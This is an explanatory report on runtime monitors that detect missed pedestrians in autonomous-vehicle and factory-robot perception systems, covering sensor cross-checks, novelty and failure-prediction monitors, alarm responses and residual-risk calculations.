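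*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team first tried this on a one-eighth-scale model car. They used three scenes in which nothing moved. In two of them, they placed a wooden dummy where the lidar network would detect it and the camera network would not. The monitor raised an alarm when the dummy was inside the safety zone but not when it was outside. In the third scene, both networks detected a traffic light, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

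The 2026 test used a full-size Volkswagen in a car park. The camera network classified a poster of a car, fixed to a box, as a truck, while the lidar network did not detect a vehicle. The Volkswagen stopped when the box entered its safety zone. In another scene it stopped for a man lying on the ground, but the alarm came from a separate monitor that detects unusual images. The camera-lidar comparison has therefore caught one missed wooden dummy and one misread poster. These two cases show that the software works as designed, but not how often it would catch a missed person.

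The design also leaves open what to do when the networks disagree. Aslam and colleagues describe a majority vote, in which the system drops the results of a network that differs from the others. This requires at least three networks, and even with three it could make matters worse, because if only one network detects a pedestrian, the system would drop that detection. The alarm would still sound, so safety would depend on the car stopping in response rather than just ignoring the network that disagreed.

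### How often camera and lidar miss the same person

Much better evidence on whether the two sensors complement each other comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving, and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects:

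| | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, all distances | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| All objects, 0 to 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| All objects, 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| All objects, 30 to 50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
| All objects, beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

The camera detector missed 57.9% of the pedestrians, and the lidar detector found about a third of those. Neither detector found the rest, 37.1% of all pedestrians, so they would have caused no alarm. If the two detectors' misses were independent, that figure would be about 29%. Some of the difference arises because distant people are hard for both sensors to detect, but a gap remains within 10 metres, where 5.2% of objects were missed by both detectors, compared with an expected 2.9%.

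At that range the lidar found 72% of the objects that the camera missed, which is a substantial benefit. However, another 24% of the objects were found by only one detector, so a car that stopped for every disagreement would hardly move. With these detectors, restricting the comparison to a safety zone would not be enough to prevent this.

The figures understate how well both detectors perform, because a detection counted only if its box, seen from above, overlapped the labelled box with an IoU of more than 0.3. A pedestrian's box 70 centimetres square would therefore count as a miss if it were placed 40 centimetres too far away. Cameras measure distance less accurately than lidar, so some of the camera's misses were probably people detected in slightly the wrong place. A monitor that allowed more distance between matching boxes would raise fewer false alarms, but in a crowd it might match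 one sensor's detection of a person with the other sensor's detection of someone nearby.

The camera helps most with small objects. Of the pedestrians, 13.7% were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of the trucks, because a pedestrian reflects far fewer laser pulses. The same pattern appeared in two other datasets, KITTI and Waymo's. Cao and colleagues did not separate the data by weather or light, so these results provide little evidence about how much the camera helps in fog or darkness.

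### People who vanish

A system can also check a detector's current output against its recent output. If the detector detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead and then detects nobody, it has probably missed the pedestrian, unless they have left the camera's view or gone behind something.

Yang and Wang (2025) turned this idea into a precise rule in *Taming Silent Failures*. Once the detector has classified an object as a pedestrian within 30 metres in front of the car, it must keep detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames until the object leaves the area. Software converted the rule into a small monitoring program, which used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

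The monitor, called FAME, was tested in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a detector from 2020. In 100 ordinary scenarios it raised no false alarms. In another 100, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and FAME caught 29 of these failures. In one of the failures it caught, the car turned towards a low sun and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. FAME raised an alarm because the pedestrian had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area.

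The rule missed two failures, both involving pedestrians whom the detector had labelled as something else, such as a statue, because it applies only to objects already recognised as pedestrians. It would not have helped in Tempe, where the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, and it can't help with someone who steps out from behind a van and is never detected. It might have done better in San Francisco, because the taxi had recognised the woman as a pedestrian and began to lose track of her about a second before she landed in its lane.

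A high score such as 29 out of 31 is to be expected, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The sample is also small, and by a standard calculation the result is consistent with a true rate from 79% to 99%.

Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6% of scenarios, or about two an hour if each scenario lasted a minute. The rate could be higher on real streets, because the ordinary scenarios had clear visibility, while real pedestrians constantly pass behind parked cars, trees and each other. A monitor has to distinguish a hidden person from one who is visible but no longer detected, and the rule alone does not do this. An alarm may be sensible in both cases, since a person behind a parked car can reappear, but a driverless car can't brake hard for every alarm.

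### Movement as evidence

A system with a fixed camera can detect people by their motion, without any training data. The simplest motion detectors compare each image with the one before and mark the areas that have changed. Kurzidem and colleagues added a motion detector to their factory system as a fallback, mainly for workers in unusual poses. A person in a fire suit may look nothing like the people in the training images, but their walking still changes the picture. The cameras also measure depth, which makes the motion detection more stable.

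A motion detector misses a person who keeps still, such as a worker who has fainted beside the robot. It also responds to the robot arm itself and to driverless carts, which should not stop the arm. Engineers could make the system ignore movement inside the box of a detected cart, but then neither method would protect a worker whom the network mistook for a cart. Simple motion detection is much less useful on a moving vehicle, because the whole image changes from one frame to the next.

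The factory system also has three ceiling cameras that view the robot from different angles. If a box hides a worker from one camera, the others may still have a clear view. This handles occlusion better than a second sensor in the same place would, but all three images go to the same kind of network, which may fail to recognise a person in a fire suit from any angle. Kurzidem's team had not yet evaluated these safeguards, so the combination has no measured miss rate.

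The Clausthal design also has a fallback that needs no training. It groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. This could find an upright person in strange clothing, but it might miss someone lying in the road, whose shape is not much like an upright cylinder. The team has not yet tested the switch to this fallback.

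### When both sources fail together

The main objection to all these checks is that two sources can fail for the same reason, with fog as the standard example. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that different sensors' errors are close to independent. Radar works in bad weather but can make errors around metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argue that it makes the camera miss objects and makes the lidar report objects that aren't there when its light bounces off droplets.

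The argument is good for radar and a camera, but weaker for lidar and a camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces among the things that weaken a lidar's signal. Lidar can therefore miss people in fog as well as report ghosts, and both lidar and a camera could have trouble detecting someone in dark, light-absorbing clothes at night. Radar works much better in darkness and bad weather, although reflections can produce ghosts and dirt or water on its surface can weaken it.

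Vibration or heat can also shift a sensor's mounting, and two sensors' clocks can drift apart. Either problem may make the sensors report one person in two places, which a monitor would treat as a disagreement. Possenti's team published software that adds 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings, including combinations of faults. Developers could use it to find which faults make a monitor raise false alarms and which make both of its sources miss the same person.

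Two different networks often fail on the same images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of paired networks, even when they had separate training data, different designs and different starting points. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always failed together. With a correlation of 0.6, two networks that each get 5% of images wrong would both be wrong on about 3%, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the correlation to zero, but it also made each network less accurate.

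Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better, but their errors were still not independent. These experiments used small pictures of letters, digits and everyday objects, so the 0.6 figure can't be applied directly to pedestrians. But in Schwaiger's experiment on real photographs, the second person detector also found few of the people the first one missed.

The body-part results suggest that training a network to detect something different can help more than training another copy. The part detector was trained on the same photographs as the person detector, but of the images in which the person detector missed someone, it caught two to twelve times as many as a second person detector did. Even a single network with both outputs worked, although the outputs shared nearly all of it. Detecting parts has limits, because a dirty lens hides hands and faces as well as whole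 bodies, and a fire suit changes how all of them look. A different sensor can help with the lens, and a method that doesn't depend on appearance can help with the suit, but neither helps if a van blocks the view. The second source then has to be somewhere else, like the extra cameras on the factory ceiling.

Engineers can use one source to check another only if they keep the two separate until the comparison. The usual design combines camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings, which is often more accurate than any sensor alone but leaves no independent result to check it against. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) contrasts this with separate channels, such as one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each good enough for the car to drive safely without the other. This is a demanding standard. Cao and colleagues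 found that neither the camera detector nor the lidar detector alone detected even half of the pedestrians.

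## Can a monitor predict a miss from the image or from the network itself?

Some monitors look for signs of trouble in the camera image, or in the numbers the detector calculates while processing it, and need no second detector or sensor. They can only estimate how likely the detector is to be wrong because a machine in operation has no correct answer to compare the detector's answer with, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. The best monitors do this well on everyday photographs, but much less well on images that look different. On driving data, a recent monitor could catch nearly every miss only by raising false alarms most of the time.

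### Image, activations or output

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts monitors by whether they examine a network's input, its output or its activations, which are the numbers the network calculates in between. The paper's main table lists 16 monitors, and only one is designed to detect missed objects. Most of the others look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data, or for images that someone has altered to fool the network.

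Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple input monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges. The team set a normal range for each property from the training images, leaving out the most extreme values. The monitor rejects an image if any property is outside its range. For example, if the normal range for brightness is 60 to 180, the monitor rejects an image with a brightness of 200.

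The simplest activation monitors work in a similar way. They record the lowest and highest value of each activation on the training images and raise an alarm when a new value is outside that range. This can overlook unusual combinations. Suppose that a network has only two activations, and that five training images produced the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). A new image produces (1, 5). Each number is within its normal range, but the two have never differed before. A monitor can detect this by measuring the distance to the nearest training example, which is (3, 3):

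√((1 − 3)² + (5 − 3)²) = √8 ≈ 2.8

Every training example is only 1.4 from its nearest neighbour, so a monitor with a limit of 2 would raise an alarm. Real monitors use many more numbers. One monitor in *TRIM*, the study of a lidar detector's activity from frame to frame, compares 3,200 numbers per frame and averages the squared distances to the 50 nearest examples.

Output monitors measure how uncertain the detector is. One common measure is entropy, calculated from the probability *p* that the network gives to each possible answer:

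Entropy = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

The entropy is 0.69 if a network gives "person" and "background" 50% each, but only 0.10 if it gives them 2% and 98%. The monitor raises an alarm when the entropy is high, so it will not raise one for a crouching worker whom the network confidently classifies as background.

Networks are often confident when they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothes. It gave a single digit a probability of at least 95% for about 4,000 of them. In *TRIM*'s tests, a monitor that raised an alarm when the detector's highest score was low did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and at least one of those usually gets a high score.

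### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous and familiar data are not always safe. For example, a detector can miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street because a parked car hides their legs, even though the training data contain thousands of similar scenes. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would accept that image. It would reject an image of someone standing beside an overturned lorry if the detector had never seen an overturned lorry before, even if the detector found the person. SMIRK's filter probably rejected correct detections of the construction worker for being unfamiliar.

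Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should therefore look for inputs that its particular network gets wrong, which they call "out of model scope", rather than unfamiliar inputs. They also point out that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. When they doubled the brightness of some small test pictures, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, and at four times the brightness it fell to 38%. The doubled pictures might count as unfamiliar, but a monitor that rejected them all would reject four correct answers for every wrong one.

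To find out how much a perfect novelty detector would help, the team simulated one. They could do this because they had put together the test sets and knew which pictures were unfamiliar. They ran 54 tests with different networks and kinds of unfamiliar picture. The detector did best when the unfamiliar pictures showed types of object that the network had never learned, since the network always got those wrong. Even then, the detector typically let through more than 7% of the network's errors, all on familiar pictures. It let through a larger share when the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network.

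These results probably overstate how well novelty detection predicts misses on the road. Each test paired a set of familiar images with a whole set of unfamiliar ones, but nearly everything on a normal drive is familiar. If 100 of 10,000 frames are unfamiliar, and a person detector misses someone in half of those and in 5% of the rest, it makes 50 errors on unfamiliar frames and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag only the 100 unfamiliar frames, so it would catch 9% of the errors, and half of its alarms would be false.

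Dario and colleagues' runway tests show the same problem with real monitors. Their detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. They compared the input monitor with an activation monitor and with a third that checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. The last two columns of this table are not in the paper but follow from its results:

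| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejected images that contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Input | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Activations | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in the last column, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at detecting errors. The activation monitor was clearly better. The team built it only from activations that led to correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. But it examines the activations behind each box, so it has little information to use when the detector misses something and draws no box.

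The ranking changed when the team damaged the images. With the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82% of them. The input monitor rejected every image, while the activation monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. An input monitor is therefore useful for detecting a broken camera or a badly blurred picture. But it also rejected every image with moderate blur, although the detector was right on 58% of them. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

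### Why activations may not show that something is new

Guérin and colleagues say that novelty is the wrong thing to look for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that a trained network's activations and confidence often cannot reveal novelty. A network learns only the features that help with its task. The team showed dogs to a network trained to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks. The network had not needed the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so its activations for dogs were much like those for cats.

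The team measured the result with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image it should flag than to one it should not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A standard distance measure scored 0.537 at telling the dog images from the familiar ones.

Larger networks did not solve the problem. A simple classifier trained on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor would have, still could not fully separate the two on difficult datasets. If a person detector's activations for someone in a fire suit look like those for a metal cabinet, a distance measure will not flag them as unusual.

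Novelty monitors still have one practical advantage over monitors that predict failure directly, because they don't require developers to collect examples of failure.

### A wide angle as a warning

Zimmermann and colleagues' Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP) is a monitor built to predict missed people. It checks YOLOv8, a widely used detector, with help from a general-purpose vision model such as DINO, which learned to describe images without human labels. DINO's description of an image can reflect things that make people hard to detect, such as unusual poses, poor light and objects in the way. YOLOv8's activations reflect how the detector processed the image.

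KGFP condenses each description into a list of 64 numbers and treats the two lists as arrows in the same space. It then calculates the angle θ between the arrows **a** and **b**:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

If each list has only two numbers, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or an angle of about 16 degrees, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0, or an angle of 90 degrees. The team trained KGFP on images labelled "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had missed anyone and "safe" otherwise, so that a wide angle would signal a likely miss. KGFP rejects images whose angle is too wide.

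This table shows YOLOv8's recall on the COCO photographs that each monitor accepted. The team set every monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it refused 5% of the safe images.

| Monitor | Recall among accepted images |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Three novelty methods using YOLOv8's activations | 65.1% to 65.5% |
| Trained classifier using only DINO's description | 69.1% |
| KGFP with an ordinary classifier instead of the angle | 83.7% |
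| KGFP | 84.5% |

The novelty methods barely improved on having no monitor. The team acknowledges that this comparison is a little unfair, because KGFP learned from labelled failures and the novelty methods did not. The two trained classifiers are a fairer comparison. Combining the two descriptions improves the results a great deal, but replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier worsens them by less than one percentage point. The team credits the angle with giving KGFP an advantage over direct classification, but that advantage is small on these figures.

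### What happens to the refused images

Recall rises with KGFP because it is calculated without the refused images, which contain many of YOLOv8's misses. KGFP does not find any of the people YOLOv8 misses. The reported 56.6% reduction in missed people is a reduction in the miss rate among accepted images, from 35.7% to 15.5%. When a car refuses an image, it still has to respond to anyone in front of it.

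The 5% false-alarm rate covers only the safe images, and the recall figures show that KGFP must also refuse many others. Suppose the photographs contain 1,000 people, of whom YOLOv8 finds 643. If it finds 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, those images contain at most 761 people, because 84.5% of 761 is 643. The refused images therefore contain at least 239 people, or 24% of the total.

Even that figure assumes that YOLOv8 finds nobody in the refused images, so the real share must be higher. If YOLOv8 found 40% of the people in those images, they would contain about 45% of everyone in the photographs. (These calculations are not in the paper.) The share would be lower with a detector that missed fewer people to begin with.

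The label "unsafe" is also very broad. An image in which the detector misses one distant face in a crowd counts the same as one in which it misses the only person present. Unlike the body-part monitor, KGFP does not show where the missed person is. It also has to run a second large network in addition to the detector. The team has not yet measured the delay, and suggests checking only some video frames to save time.

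### Paintings, sketches and bad weather

The team also tested KGFP on COCO-O, which contains six kinds of altered or unusual image, including sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather. Average recall among the accepted images was 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. KGFP achieved 85% recall only on ordinary images, although in the paper's conclusion the team claims that figure for new visual domains too.

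The weather images are the most relevant to cars, which rarely need to detect people in paintings. Recall on the weather images rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the miss rate fell by about a sixth, compared with more than half on ordinary photographs.

A novelty method did better than KGFP on two of the six kinds of image. Recall on sketches was 34.1% with the better novelty method and 29.5% with KGFP, and on images of handmade objects it was 38.5% and 37.0%. YOLOv8 fails on most of these images because they look very unlike photographs, so unfamiliarity predicts failure reasonably well here.

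### Watching several frames

KGFP judges one image at a time. A miss may develop gradually as a person disappears behind a van or moves away and reflects fewer laser pulses, so earlier frames might help predict it. *TRIM* tested this in 2026 with CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on the nuScenes recordings of city driving.

The monitor, also called TRIM, summarises each group of CenterPoint's activations with five numbers: the average, the spread, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Storing all the activations would take too much memory and time. A small network then uses the summaries from four frames covering 1.5 seconds to estimate the probability that the detector is missing something in the latest frame.

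The team counted a frame as an error if the detector missed any road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side. A detection more than 3 metres from the object did not count as finding it. By this definition, 918 of the 6,019 test frames contained an error. The results do not separate pedestrians from vehicles.

Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The nearest-neighbour method described earlier scored 0.617. When the team set the monitor to catch 95% of the errors, the share of good frames that it wrongly flagged fell from 81.8% to 75.9%. Other settings of the four-frame version produced fewer false alarms but missed more errors. The last column here is not in the paper:

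| Errors caught | Good frames wrongly flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

When set to catch 95% of errors, the monitor flags about 79% of all frames. Its alarms are correct only slightly more often than if it flagged every frame, which would be correct 15% of the time.

The improvement from the extra frames is small and may not be the same on other roads. Three training runs gave nearly identical scores, but this does not show how much the result depends on the choice of recordings. The test frames came from only 150 recordings, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of frames from separate recordings would. The monitor scored 0.736 on one set of recordings and 0.704 on another, a bigger difference than the extra frames made. But both versions were tested on the same recordings,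 so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone.

In a version with more activations, two frames gave most of the gain from extra context: the score rose from 0.679 with one frame to 0.694 with two and 0.697 with eight.

The team also tested whether the monitor could predict errors before they happened. It scored 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.687 for errors 1.5 seconds ahead, about as well as for the current frame. The team notes that lasting errors may explain part of this result. If the detector is already missing a cyclist, it will probably still be missing them half a second later, so some of the misses counted as predicted may have begun before the prediction was made.

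The team presents TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism. The part that processes the summaries takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. TRIM's alarms could support other evidence, such as a disagreement between camera and lidar, but they would be of little use by themselves.

### Where the examples of failure come from

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, used labelled failures to train a monitor that predicts which objects a detector will miss, without needing access to the detector's inner workings. All such monitors depend on labelled examples, which developers create by running the detector on images with known contents and recording where it fails. TRIM's training data contained 3,040 frames with an error and 19,467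 without.

Error frames are usually the minority, so a monitor could score well in training by always predicting success. *LFA* (2026), which monitors camera detectors, avoids this by giving each error frame extra weight, equal to the number of good frames divided by the number of error frames. If one frame in ten contains an error, each error frame counts nine times as much as a good one. Weighting cannot add kinds of failure that are missing from the training data. If no training image shows a worker in a fire suit, the monitor has no example of the detector missing one.

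The examples also contain the labellers' mistakes. If the labellers and the detector both miss a child, the monitor learns to accept similar images.

Retraining a detector can make its monitor out of date, because the detector's failures change. Developers then have to collect new failures and at least test the monitor again. An input monitor that checks only brightness or blur can stay the same as long as the training images do.

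The two approaches miss different failures, which is an argument for using both. A novelty monitor can react to something nobody thought to label, while a trained monitor can recognise familiar situations in which the detector often fails. But their false alarms also add up, and in the runway tests the three monitors together rejected 39% of the images on which the detector was right.

Better detectors make it harder to train this kind of monitor because they produce fewer failures to learn from. If a car failed in only one of every two million pedestrian encounters, collecting as many failures as TRIM had would take about six billion encounters. Developers would have to use milder misses instead, such as a distant pedestrian lost for one frame, and then show that a monitor trained on those also detects the rare misses that injure people.

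## What should follow an alarm, and how much risk does monitoring remove?

An alarm protects people only if the machine acts on it. Most studies of monitors don't specify how the machine should respond to an alarm, according to Ferreira and colleagues. The right response depends mainly on how much time is left, and a machine moving at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in every tenth of a second that the monitor takes.

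The car in the earlier example needs 19 metres to stop from that speed, including half a second to react. Suppose its detector misses a person standing 19 metres ahead. If a monitor catches the miss with no extra delay, the car stops just in time. If the monitor adds 0.1 seconds, the car hits the person at 17 km/h, and if it waits 0.3 seconds for three more frames, the car hits them at 29 km/h.

### What each response needs

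This table gives rough figures for a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. They exclude the monitor's delay and the time the brakes take to respond.

| Response | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fully to a stop (8 m/s²) | 1.7 s | 12 m |
| Make a controlled stop (4 m/s²) | 3.5 s | 24 m |
| Slow gently to 30 km/h (2 m/s²) | 2.8 s | 31 m |
| Drop 14 m further behind the car in front by driving at 40 km/h | 5 s | 56 m |
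| Wait 2.7 s for a human, who then brakes fully | 4.5 s | 50 m |

Only full braking is much use when the missed person is close. The gentler responses suit vaguer warnings, such as a blurred image or a disagreement about something far away, so a system can save hard braking for strong evidence. If a vague warning turns out to be real, a car that has already slowed to 30 km/h can stop in 8.5 metres instead of 19. If it is false, the car has lost a few seconds.

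Another option is to hand control to a simpler backup controller. In the design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a monitor watches the machine's state and switches to the backup when the main controller's next command would be unsafe. The switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the machine safe. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the car could still stop.

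This works well when the wall's position is known. It is much harder when the fault lies in the detector, because the backup also needs accurate information about where people are. Ferreira and colleagues say that engineers can rarely build a simple controller that drives without machine learning, so most systems fall back on a human or an emergency stop. Sometimes the system can correct its perception instead, for example by switching to a spare sensor or examining part of the scene at higher resolution.

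### Handing over to a human

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take over from an automated car. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. It summarises an analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds, twice the distance it needs to stop.

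In records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond, but they were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road. Drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.6 seconds if they were young and 4.3 if they were older. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed around the average driver would give many people too little time.

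Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve as drivers get more time, but get worse when the warning comes much too early. Drivers may mistake an early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it.

A handover therefore suits problems that the car can detect well in advance, such as the end of the road section it is approved for. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated driving on motorways, the car normally asks the driver to take over, and carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. But if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not avoid a collision, the car has to make an emergency manoeuvre itself. At 50 km/h, that applies to anything less than about 19 metres ahead.

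Remote operators usually have to help after the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to a lost radio connection. A lost connection may also cut off the operator. The operator has to understand an unfamiliar scene, judge whether the original problem has gone and decide whether the car can move. One person may supervise several cars and have nothing to do for long periods before a sudden emergency. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely in these conditions, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

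### When stopping is the danger

Kröger and Brettin stress that a minimal risk manoeuvre leads to the least risky state available, which may still be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. A car has to perceive its surroundings to choose the least risky place to stop, but a failure of perception may be the reason it is stopping.

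Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of stops that caused trouble. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 that robotaxis kept stopping in traffic lanes and blocking buses and trams. That year, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of the city's North Beach district. In Austin, robotaxis that pulled over because of severe weather in 2024 partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, another robotaxi reportedly got in the way of an ambulance crew heading to a fatal shooting.

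These reports come mostly from news stories and officials' complaints, so they can't show how often stops do harm. They also don't show that a monitor's alarm caused each stop. But they show that a whole fleet can stop for the same reason, which is much more disruptive than one stopped car.

It may also take a while to get a stopped car moving. Kröger and Brettin report that the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved before the car resumes driving. In Germany, a remote supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes. In Switzerland, if the car can't move off by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it.

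Regulators may not learn when a car stops somewhere unsafe. SAE's *ADS* (2026), the engineering society's April comment on the draft UN rules for automated driving, notes that manufacturers would not have to report such a stop if the car had completed its fallback. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

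### How much risk is left

If a hazardous miss has probability *p*, and the monitor catches a share *c* of these misses in time to prevent harm, the remaining risk is

*p* × (1 − *c*)

A monitor that catches half the misses halves the risk. To reduce the risk by a factor of 10, it has to catch 90%, and for a factor of 1,000 it has to catch 99.9%. The factory robot, whose estimated failure rate was about 1,600 times its limit, would need a monitor that caught 99.94% of its failures.

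The share *c* is also smaller than the detection rate in a typical monitor study, because it depends on the response as well. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of hazardous misses, 80% of those alarms come early enough, and the response prevents injury in 90% of those cases. Then *c* is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, and the risk falls to roughly a third of its original level.

A second complete detection channel, such as one based on a different sensor, seems to promise far more. If two channels each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million:

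1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a van blocking the view. Those shared misses alone occur at a rate of

10% × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

The other 90% of misses coincide less than once in a million, so they hardly matter. The pair is 100 times worse than first calculated, and only ten times better than one channel. Making each channel's separate misses rarer would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes.

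Ten per cent is optimistic for the detectors tested so far. In the comparison of camera and lidar on city streets, the lidar detector also missed 28% of the objects within ten metres that the camera detector missed. Even a perfect response to every disagreement at that range would therefore reduce the camera's misses by a factor of less than four.

### The burden of false alarms

A monitor that checks ten frames a second and gives a false alarm in one check in 1,000 will give 36 false alarms an hour. If each one stopped the machine for two minutes, the stops would add up to 72 minutes for every hour of operation, and the machine would never move. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, the monitor could give no more than one in 3.6 million checks.

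False alarms often last for several frames, as misses do, so there would be fewer separate stops than checks that raise a false alarm. Requiring three consecutive alarms before stopping would remove only the false alarms that last one or two frames, and a vehicle at 50 km/h would travel another 2.8 metres during the two extra frames.

Real emergencies are so rare that even a good monitor's alarms will mostly be false. Suppose a car has one hazardous miss in 1,000 hours, and its monitor catches every one but also gives one false alarm an hour. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. People who receive such alarms learn to respond slowly or not at all, a problem called alarm fatigue. If 100 such cars reported to one control room, an alarm would arrive about every 36 seconds. If each alarm took two minutes to handle, more than three operators would be busy all the time, and they would see a real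 alarm about once every ten hours.

False alarms can also injure people directly, so they belong in the calculation of risk. If the monitor causes *f* needless responses an hour, and each has a probability *h* of causing an equally serious accident, the total is

*p* × (1 − *c*) + *f* × *h*

Suppose *p* is one hazardous miss in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches half, which prevents one accident in 2,000 hours. If the monitor also makes the car brake hard once an hour for no reason, and one in 2,000 of those stops causes an accident, it causes as many accidents as it prevents. A gentler response makes *h* smaller, but it may also make *c* smaller.

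### Judging the monitor by its effect

The best way to measure a monitor's effects is to run the same journeys with and without it. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulator studies that do this and count both the accidents the monitor prevents and its unnecessary interventions. In one study, a set of monitors prevented every case in which a neural network would have steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway. Ferreira and colleagues also cite evidence that tests on stored images make the software look safer than it is, because some safety violations appear only when it is controlling the vehicle.

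Dario and colleagues used a simpler version of this approach for their runway detector. They measured three things, each as a share of all the images:

- **Safety gain:** images with an error that the monitor rejects.
- **Residual hazard:** images with an error that the monitor accepts.
- **Availability cost:** images without an error that the monitor rejects.

The first two always add up to the detector's original error rate, 20.2%. The last column of this table, which is not in the paper, gives the share of accepted images that still contain an error.

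| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
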